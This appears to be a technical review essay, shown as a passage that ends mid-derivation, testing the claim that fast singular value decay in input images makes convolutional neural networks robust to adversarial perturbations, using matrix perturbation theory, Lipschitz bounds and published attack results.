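# Singular values of input images and the adversarial robustness of convolutional neural networks

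## What are the singular values of an image, and what does it mean for a network to be smooth?

The singular values of a digital image are the weights in one particular way of writing the image as a sum of simple patterns. In *Convolutional Neural Networks with Transformed Input based on Robust Tensor Network Decomposition*, Ong, Ng and Kuo (2018) proposed that the faster these weights fall off, the more stably a convolutional neural network responds to the image. By their account, it is harder to make the network misclassify such an image with small, deliberate changes.

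Convolutional neural networks are a family of image classifiers, programs that take in the pixels of a picture and return a label such as "cat" or "truck". They do well on ordinary pictures, but in a great many cases someone who knows the network can compute a change to the picture, often invisible on a screen, that changes its label. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with built-in limits on this kind of failure, points out that such changes take little computation to find but rarely occur by chance, so random noise is a poor test of a network. The proposal that a picture's singular values explain part of this failure is attractive because anyone can measure them without access to the network.

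### The singular values of one image

A greyscale image is a matrix A of brightness values, here running from 0 for black to 1 for white. The singular value decomposition (SVD) factors this matrix as

A = UΣVᵀ

where the columns of U, and likewise those of V, have length one and stand at right angles to each other, and Σ is zero except on its diagonal. The diagonal holds the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0. Multiplying the factors out turns the image into a weighted sum:

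A = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term uⱼvⱼᵀ is a rank-one pattern, an image in which every row is a multiple of vⱼᵀ. The entries of uⱼ are the multiples. A 28×28 image needs at most 28 such patterns. The SVD computes its patterns from each image, whereas a Fourier or wavelet transform uses a fixed set for all images.

A four-pixel image with rows (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) has singular values 1.0 and 0.2. The first is the weight of a flat grey pattern, with 0.5 everywhere, and the second is the weight of a checkerboard with rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). Adding the weighted patterns gives back the original image, with 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 on the diagonal and 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 off it. Raising the contrast so that the rows become (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) leaves both patterns unchanged, but the weights are now 1.0 and 0.8. The singular value decay is therefore steep in the low-contrast image and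 shallow in the high-contrast one.

Keeping only the k largest singular values gives the rank-k approximation of the image. By the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, no other matrix of rank k or less is closer to the original. *A Singular Value Perspective on Model Robustness* (Jere, Kumar and Koushanfar, 2020) uses this theorem to build simplified versions of photographs. The error, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel errors (the Frobenius norm), equals the square root of the summed squares of the discarded singular values. In the four-pixel example, k = 1 leaves flat grey in both cases. Each pixel of the faint checkerboard is off by 0.1, for a total error of 0.2, and each pixel of the bold one is off by 0.4, for a total of 0.8. These totals equal the discarded singular values. When the singular values decay steeply, a few patterns therefore account for most of the image.

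Ong and colleagues describe the singular values of real-life images as decaying exponentially, roughly as σⱼ ≈ c·e^(−βj). On a logarithmic scale this is a straight line, and its slope, −β, gives a single number for comparing the decay in different images. A slope of −0.1 means that each singular value is about 10 percent smaller than the one before it. Doubling the brightness of the whole image doubles every singular value but doesn't change the slope, so images of different overall brightness can still be compared.

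A colour image has red, green and blue brightness values at each pixel, so it is an array with three indices, whereas the SVD applies to arrays with two. Jere and colleagues therefore decompose each colour channel separately. Ong and colleagues instead use TT-SVD, the tensor-train decomposition algorithm that Oseledets (2011) introduced in *Tensor-Train Decomposition*. It performs a sequence of SVDs, one fewer than the number of indices, so a colour image needs two. They order the indices as row, channel, column. For a 32×32-pixel image, the algorithm first arranges the array as a 32×96 matrix, with one matrix row for each image row, and computes its SVD. It stores U, regroups the remainder ΣVᵀ as a 96×32 matrix and computes the SVD of that. If the first SVD is not truncated, the regrouped remainder has the same nonzero singular values as the original array arranged in the same 96×32 shape,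 as the reference page *TT-SVD Algorithm* explains. The image's decay rate is the average over the two SVDs. The two matrices have matching dimensions, in reverse order, because the channel index is in the middle. If it were last, the final matrix would be 1,024×3 and have only three singular values, too few for a meaningful slope. Truncating the SVDs does not quite give the best possible approximation, but Oseledets proved that, for three indices, the error is at most √2 times the optimum for the same ranks.

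### One image and a whole dataset

The word "spectrum" can also refer to a property of a whole dataset. A 32×32 colour picture is a list of 3,072 numbers, or a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, so a dataset is a cloud of points. The dataset spectrum is the set of eigenvalues of the cloud's covariance matrix. These are the variances of the cloud along its principal directions, starting with the direction in which the pictures differ most. Directions along which the pictures vary little or not at all are called off-subspace directions.

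A picture's singular values describe how its rows relate to its columns, while the dataset spectrum describes how the pictures in a collection differ from one another. Neither determines the other. Suppose every picture in a collection is black except for one white pixel in a random place. Each picture has only one nonzero singular value, which is the steepest possible decay, but the collection varies equally in almost every direction, so its dataset spectrum is nearly flat. Now suppose a collection consists of one picture of television static dimmed to different degrees. Each picture's singular values decay slowly, but the collection varies along only one direction. Similarly, shuffling the pixels of every picture in the same way leaves the dataset spectrum unchanged but can completely change each picture's singular values. A finding about dataset spectra is therefore not evidence for a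 claim about single images.

### What a convolutional network computes

In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) uses a small network that takes a 28×28 greyscale picture of a piece of clothing as input. The first layer has 32 filters, each a 3×3 grid of learned weights. Each filter slides over the picture, multiplies the nine pixels at every position by its nine weights, and adds up the results. This produces 32 maps of 28×28 numbers. The ReLU activation function sets the negative numbers to zero, and max-pooling keeps the largest number in each 2×2 block, which reduces the maps to 14×14. The second layer repeats these steps with 64 filters, each applied to all 32 maps, and produces 64 maps of 7×7 numbers. A final layer combines these 3,136 numbers linearly into ten scores, one for each kind of clothing, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. The margin is the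 correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes.

The scores change continuously as the picture changes, while the label stays the same until it jumps to another. Brau and colleagues note that no classifier can be smooth in the strict sense unless it gives every image the same label, so "smooth" always describes a network's scores.

The basic measure of this is the gradient of a score with respect to the picture. It has one entry for each pixel, which is the rate at which the score rises as that pixel brightens. A small change δ moves the score by about ∇F(x)·δ, so when the gradient is long, a small, well-chosen change can move the score a lot.

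The Lipschitz constant turns this into a bound. It is the smallest number L for which

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′; in words, the largest ratio of output change to input change. Over all inputs this is the global constant. Restricting x and x′ to the neighbourhood of one picture gives a local constant, which can only be smaller or equal. For a single score, the constant is the length of the longest gradient in the region, as Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, set out in their review. The claim of Ong, Ng and Kuo has to concern the local constant. The global one is a single number for the whole network, and it can't differ between a picture with steep decay and one with shallow decay.

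Nobody can compute the exact Lipschitz constant of a network of realistic size, so researchers calculate upper and lower bounds. An upper bound is the product of the layers' constants, which are 1 for ReLU and the largest singular value of the weight matrix for each convolutional or linear layer. (These are singular values of the network, not of any picture.) A lower bound is the length of the longest gradient over a sample of real pictures. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, computed both for ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, on the photo collection ImageNet, and found them about 40 orders of magnitude apart. In a toy problem with two-dimensional inputs, they checked a million points directly and estimated the constant at 144, compared with a lower bound of 136 and an upper bound of 389. Gradients at real pictures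 therefore seem to give a much better estimate than the upper bound, though a two-dimensional problem is weak evidence about photographs with 150,000 pixel values. A test on a related network gives some further support, because blending the pictures with the longest gradients produced gradients less than twice as long, a small increase compared with the 40 orders of magnitude between the bounds.

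The smoothness of the function differs from the smoothness of an image. An image is smooth if brightness changes gradually from one pixel to the next, as in a photograph of fog, while a function is smooth if its scores change gradually from one whole picture to a slightly different one. In the simplest classifier, the score is a weighted sum of the pixels, w·x. Its gradient is w at every picture, so the local Lipschitz constant is the same for a photograph of fog as for one of gravel. In a network with ReLU, the gradient does depend on the picture, because the picture determines which numbers ReLU sets to zero. The function can therefore be smoother around smooth images, but the definitions don't require it.

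### Attacks, and training against them

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, bounded in a stated norm, that an attacker chooses to make the network misclassify it. The two most common norms are ℓ2 and ℓ∞. The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary length of the change, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The ℓ∞ norm is the size of its largest entry, so an ℓ∞ limit of ε lets the attacker alter every pixel by up to ε. Limits in the two norms are not interchangeable. On 32×32 colour images, a common ℓ∞ limit is 8/255, about 3 percent of the brightness range. Changing all 3,072 entries by that amount gives an ℓ2 length of 1.74, more than three times the usual ℓ2 limit of 0.5 for the same images.

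Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to search for such a change. The attacker starts from a random point within the limit and repeats the step

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign ∇ₓℒ)

where ℒ is the loss, a measure of how badly the scores fit the correct label. The gradient shows, pixel by pixel, which direction makes the loss worse, and every pixel moves that way by a fixed amount α. The projection Π then pulls back any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value. Durgule also clips pixels to the valid brightness range, takes 20 steps of ε/4 each, and starts three times from different random points, keeping the worst result for each picture. The share of test pictures that the network still classifies correctly is its robust accuracy; its clean accuracy is the share without any attack.

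A failed attack is weak evidence that a network is robust, since a better search might have succeeded, and some defences have looked strong only because they hid the gradients that PGD follows. Researchers have therefore largely settled on AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that includes two self-tuning versions of PGD. *RobustBench*, a public ranking of defended networks, uses it throughout. On the robust ImageNet classifiers tested in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), accuracy was typically two to six percentage points lower under AutoAttack than under a 100-step PGD.

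The main defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns to classify perturbed images generated against it as it trains. Formally, training looks for the weights that minimise the worst loss within the limit around each training picture. PGD finds that worst case only approximately, so, as Brau and colleagues stress, the resulting robustness is not guaranteed. In practice, adversarial training makes networks more robust but less accurate on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the adversarially trained networks in *RobustBench* with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes, the most robust network reached 93.6 percent clean accuracy and 75.28 percent robust accuracy at the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. Bunzel matched 96 of the networks in that category with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, and the defended networks' clean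 accuracy was on average 7.6 points lower.

### The two links in the claim

The claim has two links. The first is between an image's spectrum and the network's smoothness. If the image's singular values fall off steeply, the network's scores should change slowly around that image, so the local Lipschitz constant should be small. Ong and colleagues argue for this link on the grounds that closely spaced singular values make an image's patterns unstable. They discuss the robustness of the network's "subspace approximation", not gradients, so the local Lipschitz constant is a translation of their idea into something measurable.

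The other link is between function smoothness and protection. Where a network's scores change slowly, an attacker needs a larger perturbation to change the label. The idea dates back to Szegedy and colleagues, who coined the term "adversarial example". They estimated how much each layer of a network could amplify a change and found large bounds, according to Brau and colleagues. But for a given rate of change, protection is proportional to the margin, the lead in score that an attacker has to erase before the label changes. Dividing all of a network's scores by 100 makes its Lipschitz constant 100 times smaller but doesn't make the network harder to attack, because every margin shrinks by the same factor. A steep spectrum could therefore make the scores around an image change more slowly without making the image harder to attack. An image could also be hard to attack because it has a wide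 margin that is unrelated to its spectrum.

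## Does a fast decay of singular values mean that an image is smooth?

Ong and colleagues take a faster decay of singular values to mean that an image is smoother, and they use this to explain why blurring an image protects it against some attacks. The singular values of smooth images do decay fast, but so do those of some extremely rough images. Rotating an image by 45 degrees can also turn a fast decay into a slow one.

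### Smooth images have a steep decay

The relevant theorem treats an image as a function κ(y, x), the brightness at height y and horizontal position x, before any division into pixels. Such a function also has singular values. They are the weights in an infinite sum of products, each a function of y times a function of x. Griebel and Li (2017), in *On the decay rate of the singular values of bivariate functions*, proved that if κ has s derivatives in x, then

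σₙ ≤ C·n^(−1/2−s)

where C depends on the size of the derivatives but not on n. To have s derivatives means that the s-th derivative has a finite mean square, and s may be a fraction. The error of the rank-k approximation then shrinks at least as fast as k^(−s). For every k there is a function with s derivatives on which no sum of k products does better than this order.

The proof shows that the image's smoothness limits how much weight rough patterns can have. The n patterns with the largest weights are orthogonal, so together they must oscillate at least as much as the n slowest waves that fit into the picture. The s-th derivative of the n-th slowest wave has a size proportional to n^s. Since the image's s-th derivative has a finite mean square, the sum of σₙ²·n^(2s) must also be finite, so the weights must fall at the stated rate.

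A picture with a jump in brightness has just under half a derivative in this sense, so the theorem guarantees a decay of roughly 1/n. Griebel and Li also discuss the function e^(−|x−y|), which looks like a bright diagonal ridge with a sharp crease along the top. Its computed singular values fall as 1/n², in line with the theorem. For a similar ridge with a rounded top, they fall as 1/n⁴. *Low-rank approximation of continuous functions in Sobolev spaces with dominating mixed smoothness* (2022) improves the decay rate by up to a factor of two for functions that are smooth in both directions together, meaning that they have suitable mixed derivatives.

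The bound can be very loose, even for smooth functions. In *Rapidly Decreasing Singular Values*, a lecture at MIT, Townsend gives the example of the 1,000×1,000 Hilbert matrix, whose entry in row j and column k is 1/(j+k−1). A matrix of rank 28 reproduces it to 15 digits, but the classic argument from smoothness, which approximates the entries by a polynomial, guarantees only that rank 719 is enough. Townsend gives a better, algebraic explanation. Multiplying each entry by j − ½ and, separately, by k − ½, then adding the two products, gives 1 for every entry, and the singular values of matrices that can be simplified in this way tend to decay fast.

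A second argument for the link uses frequencies. The Fourier transform writes an image as a sum of waves, each with a fixed horizontal and vertical frequency, and a low-pass filter keeps only the low-frequency ones. Jere and colleagues argue in an appendix that an image passed through a k×k low-pass filter has rank at most k. The filter sets all Fourier coefficients outside a k×k block to zero, so the coefficient matrix has at most k nonzero rows and therefore rank at most k. Transforming back into pixels multiplies this matrix by invertible matrices, which can't raise its rank. An image blurred strongly in this way therefore has only a few nonzero singular values.

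### A checkerboard has rank 2

The converses of both results are false, so an image whose singular values decay fast is not necessarily smooth. In a 28×28 checkerboard of single black and white pixels, every pixel differs from its horizontal and vertical neighbours by the full brightness range, so no image of this size is rougher. But like the four-pixel example earlier, the checkerboard is made of only two patterns, and its singular values are 14, 14 and then 26 zeros (own calculation).

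Moving all the odd-numbered rows to the top and all the odd-numbered columns to the left turns the checkerboard into four solid squares, two white and two black, with sharp changes only along the borders between them. The singular values are still 14 and 14, because reordering rows or columns only reorders the entries of the patterns and doesn't change their weights. The same is true of any image. For example, shuffling the rows of a photograph of fog can turn it into a mess of horizontal lines with the same singular values. Smoothness depends on which pixels are neighbours, but the singular values don't depend on the order of the rows or columns, so no formula that uses the singular values alone can measure smoothness.

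### Turning an edge changes its decay

A vertical edge between a black half and a white half has rank one, since all its rows are the same. A diagonal edge is very different. Its matrix A has ones on and below the diagonal and zeros above it, and the textbook chapter *The Singular Value Decomposition (SVD)* derives its singular values exactly. Their squares are the eigenvalues of AAᵀ. The inverse of AAᵀ has −1 on either side of the diagonal and 2 on it, except for a 1 in the last place. The eigenvalues of this inverse are 2 − 2cos θ, where θ takes the values π/(2n+1), 3π/(2n+1) and so on. Taking reciprocals and then square roots gives

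σⱼ = 1 / (2 sin((2j−1)π/(4n+2)))

for an n×n image. Aitken, in *Two Notes on Matrices*, reached the same formula for the mirror image of this triangle, and his values for n = 4 are 2.879, 1, 0.653 and 0.532, ignoring signs. For n = 28 the list begins 18.1, 6.05, 3.64 and ends at 0.50 (own calculation). The first few values are close to 18.1 times 1, 1/3 and 1/5, which is the 1/n decay that Griebel and Li's theorem gives for a jump. The vertical edge contains the same jump, but the theorem needs smoothness in only one of the two directions, and along the vertical direction this picture is perfectly smooth.

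A simple count of roughness is the number of neighbouring pixel pairs, out of 1,512 in a 28×28 image, that differ in brightness. In these black-and-white pictures every difference is the full range, so the counts are comparable (own calculations):

| 28×28 image | Neighbouring pairs that differ | Singular values |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical edge | 28 | 19.8, then zeros |
| Diagonal edge | 54 | 18.1, 6.05, 3.64, …, 0.50 |
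| Four solid squares | 56 | 14, 14, then zeros |
| Checkerboard | 1,512 | 14, 14, then zeros |

The diagonal edge has a somewhat higher count than the vertical one because it is longer and the pixel grid turns it into a staircase. Both are still very smooth by this count, with fewer than 4 percent of pairs differing, but the rank rises from 1 for the vertical edge to 28 for the diagonal one.

Ong and colleagues fit their slopes to the 5th to 25th singular values. Over this range, the diagonal edge image has a slope of −0.063 (own calculation). They report an average slope of −0.17 for CIFAR-10 photographs, which are slightly larger and in colour. By this measure, the edge image is rougher than a typical CIFAR-10 photograph.

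Zhang, Ganesh and colleagues (2010), in *TILT*, use this sensitivity to direction to straighten photographs of signs and building facades. They search for the rotation or change of perspective that lowers the rank, and note that a horizontal edge has rank one but becomes full rank when turned by 45 degrees. Similarly, the Austrian flag, with its horizontal stripes, has rank one, while the Scottish flag, with its diagonal cross, is essentially full rank, as Townsend points out. The disc on the Japanese flag falls in between. Its border runs in every direction, but its symmetry makes many rows and columns repeat, and Townsend's bound on its rank is only a little over half its radius in pixels.

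*A general metric for identifying adversarial images* (2018), which proposes a detector based on singular values, wrongly states that rotating an image doesn't change them. The derivation multiplies the image matrix on the left and right by orthonormal matrices, which does preserve singular values. But this multiplication mixes whole rows with each other and whole columns with each other, whereas rotating an image moves pixels around its centre. Quarter turns and mirror images preserve singular values because they only reverse or exchange the rows and columns, but rotations by most other angles change them.

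### Noise raises the tail

Random noise makes an image rougher, and the singular values usually change as Ong and colleagues expect. Suppose each pixel of an n×n image receives an independent random error with mean zero and standard deviation s. These errors form a matrix whose largest singular value is about 2s√n. *Non-asymptotic theory of random matrices* (Rudelson and Vershynin, 2010) surveys the proofs. For Gaussian noise, the average of the largest singular value is at most 2s√n at any image size. For large images, the largest singular value is close to 2s√n for any error distribution in which extreme errors are rare enough (a finite fourth moment).

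Noise affects the tail so much because it has no preferred pattern. Its squared entries add up to about n²s². A regular pattern of the same strength, such as stripes of height ±s, has the same total but only one nonzero singular value, ns. In noise, the total is spread over n singular values with a root mean square of s√n, and the largest is only twice that. For a 28×28 image with s = 0.1, the singular values of the noise run from about 1.06 down to nearly zero (own calculation).

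By Weyl's theorem, adding noise can't shift any singular value of the image by more than the largest singular value of the noise. The vertical edge's singular value of 19.8 therefore changes by about 5 percent at most, while its 27 zero singular values become a tail that comes almost entirely from the noise. *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)* (2013) shows that the patterns worth keeping when denoising a large n × n matrix are those with singular values above about 2.31s√n, where s is the standard deviation of the noise. This threshold is roughly 15 percent higher than the largest singular value that noise alone produces.

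The slope of this tail depends on where it is measured. In a 299×299 greyscale image of pure noise, singular values 5 to 25 are near the top of a long list and differ by only about 12 percent, which gives a slope of −0.007. In a 28×28 image, the same positions cover most of the list, including values close to zero, and the slope for pure noise is roughly −0.1. Both slopes were calculated for this report from the limiting distribution for large matrices. The clean diagonal edge has a slope of −0.063, so its singular values decay more slowly than those of pure noise in an image of the same size.

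On photographs of 299×299 pixels, Ong and colleagues found that adding 30 percent noise flattened the average slope from −0.072 to −0.061. Smoothing steepened it, to −0.088 with a Gaussian filter and −0.080 with a median filter. These shifts are smaller than the standard deviation between individual photographs, which is 0.019, but they go in the expected directions. Since ordinary noise can also flatten the slope, a flatter slope in an attacked image isn't by itself specific to adversarial perturbations.

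### Singular values are not frequencies

Ong and colleagues also connect large singular values with low frequencies. When they rebuilt a photograph from its 10, 20, 30, 50 and 100 largest singular values, the broad shapes appeared first and the fine detail last. Photographs usually behave this way because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness, so most of the variation is gradual. The SVD itself doesn't guarantee this. Unlike the Fourier transform, which separates an image by frequency, the SVD orders its patterns by weight, and a pattern with a large weight can oscillate as fast as the pixels allow. In the checkerboard, for example, the flat grey and the fastest possible oscillation have the same weight.

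An image can have low rank without being smooth. Vertical stripes have rank one whether they are one pixel wide or ten. A diagonal wave cos(ω(x+y)) equals cos ωx·cos ωy − sin ωx·sin ωy, so its rank is 2 at all but a few special frequencies, however fast it oscillates.

In one family of images, the singular values are the same numbers as the Fourier magnitudes of a single row. If every row is the row above it shifted by one pixel, with the last pixel wrapping around to the front, the matrix is a circulant. Aitken shows that its eigenvalues are the Fourier coefficients of one row, and its singular values are their magnitudes. The SVD still sorts them by size, not by frequency. Frequencies also help to explain the difference between vertical and diagonal edges. Any sharp jump is a mixture of waves of many frequencies. In a vertical edge, these waves all run horizontally and are constant from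 top to bottom, so one rank-one pattern can represent them all. In a diagonal edge, the waves vary in both directions and no longer fit into a single pattern. The patterns of the diagonal edge are themselves sine waves, from the slowest to the fastest.

The effects of fast singular value decay and smoothness are hard to separate in experiments on photographs. Removing the smallest singular values usually blurs a photograph, so when Jere and colleagues train networks on low-rank images, they also change the frequencies in the training data.

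## Why would closely spaced singular values make a convolutional network unstable?

Blurring usually steepens a photograph's singular value decay, but that doesn't explain why a network should respond more stably to the result. The explanation that Ong and colleagues offer concerns the singular vectors, the patterns uⱼ and vⱼ that the singular values weight. Their argument has four steps:

1. An image's singular vectors are sensitive to small changes in the image when the corresponding singular values lie close together.
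2. The singular values of natural images decay slowly, so neighbouring values do lie close together.
3. A trained convolutional network approximates its input within a subspace spanned by its filters, and the stability of this approximation depends on the image's singular vectors.
4. The network's activations, the numbers that its layers compute, therefore inherit the sensitivity, and a small perturbation can change them a lot.

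Ong and colleagues introduce the conclusion as a hypothesis, but by the end of the paper they write that the slow decay "explains the cause of adversarial examples in CNNs". Their argument fails at the third step. The first step is a theorem, and the second is true of the photographs they measured. At the average slope of −0.072 for the larger ones, each singular value is only about 7 percent smaller than the one before.

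### Singular vectors turn easily when their weights are close

Davis and Kahan proved the relevant theorem for symmetric matrices in 1970, and two years later Wedin, in *Perturbation Bounds in Connection with Singular Value Decomposition*, extended it to matrices of any shape. Let A be an image, E a perturbation and B = A + E the perturbed image. Take the subspace spanned by the r leading left singular vectors of A, and the same subspace for B. The largest angle θ between the two satisfies

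sin θ ≤ ‖E‖ / δ, where δ = σᵣ(B) − σᵣ₊₁(A)

provided that δ is positive. Here ‖E‖ is the largest singular value of the perturbation. The right singular vectors obey the same bound. The textbook *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) gives a version that needs only the gap in the original matrix: if ‖E‖ is less than about 0.29 times σᵣ − σᵣ₊₁, then sin θ is at most 2‖E‖/(σᵣ − σᵣ₊₁).

The gap is in the denominator because, when two patterns have nearly equal weights, a small perturbation can make a mixture of them the heaviest pattern. *Spectral Methods for Data Science* illustrates this with a matrix that has 1 + ε and 1 − ε on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Changing the diagonal entries to 1 and the off-diagonal entries to ε turns the leading vector by 45 degrees, however small ε is.

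The theorem gives an upper limit on how far the singular vectors turn, so a narrow gap allows a large turn but doesn't force one. For example, brightening the whole image by 1 percent turns no singular vector, whatever the gaps. For random noise, *Analysis of singular subspaces under random perturbations* (2024) describes regimes in which Wedin's bound is loose or even vacuous, because the bound requires a gap comparable to the noise level. The worst case matters more for attacks than for noise, because an attacker can choose the worst direction. But the attacker wants to change the label, and the perturbation that does this best needn't be the one that turns the singular vectors furthest.

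The theorem also concerns the subspace as a whole, so the only gap that matters is between the last singular value inside it and the first one outside. If the first ten singular values are nearly equal and the eleventh is much smaller, the first ten singular vectors can rotate freely within the subspace they span, while the subspace itself stays almost fixed.

### The slope is not the gap

The slope that Ong and colleagues measure determines the ratio of neighbouring singular values, whereas the theorem compares the difference between them with the size of the perturbation. A steeper slope moves neighbouring values further apart in ratio but can make the difference between them smaller. Suppose the singular values of two images decay exponentially from 10, with a slope of −0.1 in one image and −0.4 in the other. The gap between the first two singular values is 0.95 in the shallow image and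 3.3 in the steep one. Between the 20th and the 21st, it is 0.14 in the shallow image and 0.0016 in the steep one. From the sixth singular value on, every gap is narrower in the steep image (own calculations).

The theorem therefore gives a weaker stability guarantee for the steep image's individual singular vectors over almost the whole range in which Ong and colleagues fit their slopes, the 5th to 25th singular values. A perturbation of length 0.5, the usual ℓ2 limit for small photographs, can exceed the later gaps in both images. This doesn't refute the argument, because a pattern with a tiny weight hardly affects the image even if it turns a long way. But a steep slope alone doesn't mean that the singular vectors are stable.

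### The network never computes the singular vectors

A convolutional network multiplies an image's pixels by filter weights, which, as Ong and colleagues themselves say, are fixed once training is complete. It doesn't decompose the image, so a singular vector can turn a long way without greatly changing the result of any of these multiplications.

Take a 2×2 image with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1−g). It has one white pixel, one pixel that is darker by g, and two black pixels. Its singular values are 1 and 1−g, and each of its two patterns is a single bright pixel. Now brighten both black pixels by 0.01. The singular vectors turn by an angle θ that satisfies

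tan 2θ = 0.02 / g

The singular vectors turn by about 32 degrees with g = 0.01 and by about 1 degree with g = 0.5. Wedin's theorem gives an upper bound of 38 degrees in the first case, and in the second its bound almost equals the actual rotation (own calculations). Ong and colleagues are therefore right that spacing matters a great deal for the singular vectors.

The pixel values change by the same amount whether the gap g is 0.01 or 0.5. The change has length √(0.01² + 0.01²), or about 0.014, so the scores of a network with Lipschitz constant L change by at most 0.014L in both cases. The response of a single filter covering the image changes by exactly 0.01 times the sum of the two off-diagonal weights, regardless of g.

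The patterns can turn so far while the image barely changes because they turn together. When one pattern contributes less to a pixel, the other contributes more, and because their weights are almost equal, the changes nearly cancel in the sum. In the extreme case, g = 0, the image has two white pixels of exactly equal brightness. Any two perpendicular directions then give a valid singular value decomposition, so there are infinitely many. All of these decompositions add up to the same image, and a network with fixed weights gives that image one set of activations, although Ong and colleagues infer from this kind of ambiguity that a neuron's activation pattern is "not unique".

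L here is the global constant. The local constants at the two images can differ, but the perturbation theorem does not determine which is larger.

Ong and colleagues try to connect the filters to the singular vectors by splitting the input into a part that is irrelevant to a given neuron, A, and a weaker part that is relevant to it, ΔA. They assume that the two parts share the image's singular vectors:

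A + ΔA = U(Σ + ΔΣ)Vᵀ

A fixed filter generally doesn't divide an image into its singular patterns. If it did, the part of the image it responds to would be exposed to the close spacing of the singular values. Suppose a filter has the weight 0.5 at all four pixels of the 2×2 image above. It responds to a flat grey, which no weighting of the two single-pixel patterns can produce. The mismatch is greater in a real network, because a first-layer filter covers a patch of perhaps 3×3 pixels, while each singular pattern extends over the whole image.

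### Convolutional layers as subspace approximations

Earlier work by Kuo, the third author of the 2018 paper, helps explain the third step. *CNN as Guided Multi-layer RECOS Transform* (2017) treats each filter as an "anchor vector", a reference pattern that approximates the centre of a cluster of inputs. The filter's response measures how well a patch of the image matches this pattern. In *On Data-Driven Saak Transform*, Kuo and Chen (2017) consider all the filters of a layer together, so the responses describe the projection of the patch onto the subspace that the filters span. Any part of the patch outside this subspace is lost, which they call the approximation loss. ReLU then discards negative responses, causing a second loss, the rectification loss. Ong and colleagues refer to both losses and suggest that reducing them would make a network more stable.

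The Saak transform (subspace approximation with augmented kernels) builds such a layer from data. It collects sample patches, subtracts each patch's average brightness, computes the covariance matrix of what remains and uses the eigenvectors of this matrix as filters. It also adds the negative of each filter, so that when ReLU sets one filter's response to zero, the response of its negative passes through. The method needs no labels or gradient-based training.

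For such filters, close spacing really can cause instability. If C is the true covariance matrix of the patches and Ĉ is an estimate from a sample, the angle between the subspaces spanned by their d leading eigenvectors satisfies

sin θ ≤ 2‖Ĉ − C‖ / (λ_d − λ_{d+1})

where the λ are the eigenvalues of C. *Robust and Differentially Private Principal Component Analysis* (2025) uses the theorem in this form. It goes back to Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, who removed the need for a condition on the estimated eigenvalues. If two eigenvalues on either side of the cut-off are close, a different sample of training images could produce quite different filters.

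But these eigenvalues describe how training patches vary, so they belong to the dataset spectrum, not to the singular values of the attacked image. An attacker who alters a test image changes neither C nor Ĉ. *Robustness Of Saak Transform Against Adversarial Attacks* (Ramanathan, Manimaran and colleagues, 2019) computes its filters from clean images and applies them unchanged to attacked ones. The sampling error also seems small in practice. *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks via Feedforward Design* (Kuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) reports that the covariance matrix of 5×5 colour patches from CIFAR-10 settles after a few hundred of the 50,000 training images, partly because each image supplies 784 patches.

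Kuo and Chen also prove that the Saak transform never moves two inputs further apart. Projecting onto a full set of perpendicular unit vectors preserves distances. The pairing of filters then records each response in one of two places depending on its sign, so that (5, −3) becomes (5, 0, 0, 3). Two responses with the same sign stay the same distance apart, while the distance between responses with opposite signs, a and −b, shrinks from a + b to √(a² + b²). The transform's Lipschitz constant is therefore at most 1 at every image, whether its singular values are crowded or well separated. If a classifier built on these outputs is unstable, the amplification must happen after the transform.

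### Networks with filters of this kind are still easy to fool

Kuo and colleagues tested a related design, Saab (subspace approximation with adjusted bias), in a small network with two convolutional layers. The filters are again eigenvectors of a covariance matrix. Saab adds a constant to each response instead of doubling the filters. The constant is large enough to keep every response positive, so ReLU changes nothing and there is no rectification loss. Before pooling, a given perturbation therefore changes the first layer's responses in exactly the same way for every image. Least-squares regression sets the weights of the fully connected layers, which turn the responses into scores.

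This network classified 97.2 percent of clean MNIST digits correctly. Under DeepFool, an attack that moves an image step by step towards the nearest estimated class boundary, its accuracy fell to 2 percent on MNIST and from 62 to 16 percent on CIFAR-10. An ordinarily trained network of the same architecture did about as badly when the attack targeted it, with 2 percent on MNIST and 15 percent on CIFAR-10. Kuo and colleagues concluded that the choice of filters has little to do with the vulnerability, which they consider "rooted in the end-to-end interconnection architecture of CNNs". That diagnosis is vague, and two small networks can't establish it. It also differs from the one in the paper Kuo wrote with Ong and Ng the same year.

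In another experiment, they built three networks with identical convolutional layers but different fully connected layers. DeepFool images designed to fool one network reduced its accuracy on MNIST to 2 percent, while the other two still classified 79 and 81 percent of the same images correctly. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 16 percent for the target and 47 and 48 percent for the others. If the attack had badly disrupted the shared layers' activations, all three networks should have failed. The attack partly transferred to the other two, but most of the damage depended on how the fully connected layers used the activations.

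Ramanathan and colleagues report much better results for a Saak classifier. On CIFAR-10, three attacks lowered its accuracy by 4 to 26 percentage points, compared with 84 points for an undefended network, although its accuracy on clean images was only 74.6 percent. But they don't describe any attack computed against the Saak classifier itself. The Saab network also looked robust to attacks computed against another network, with 59 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under DeepFool images made for the ordinarily trained network.

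### What would make the argument work

The argument would work for a system that does compute each image's singular vectors, for example one that replaces every image with its rank-k approximation before classifying it. Wedin derived a bound for this case. If Aₖ and Bₖ are the rank-k approximations of the original and the perturbed image, then

‖Bₖ − Aₖ‖ ≤ ‖E‖ · (3 + σₖ₊₁(A)/δ + σₖ₊₁(B)/δ)

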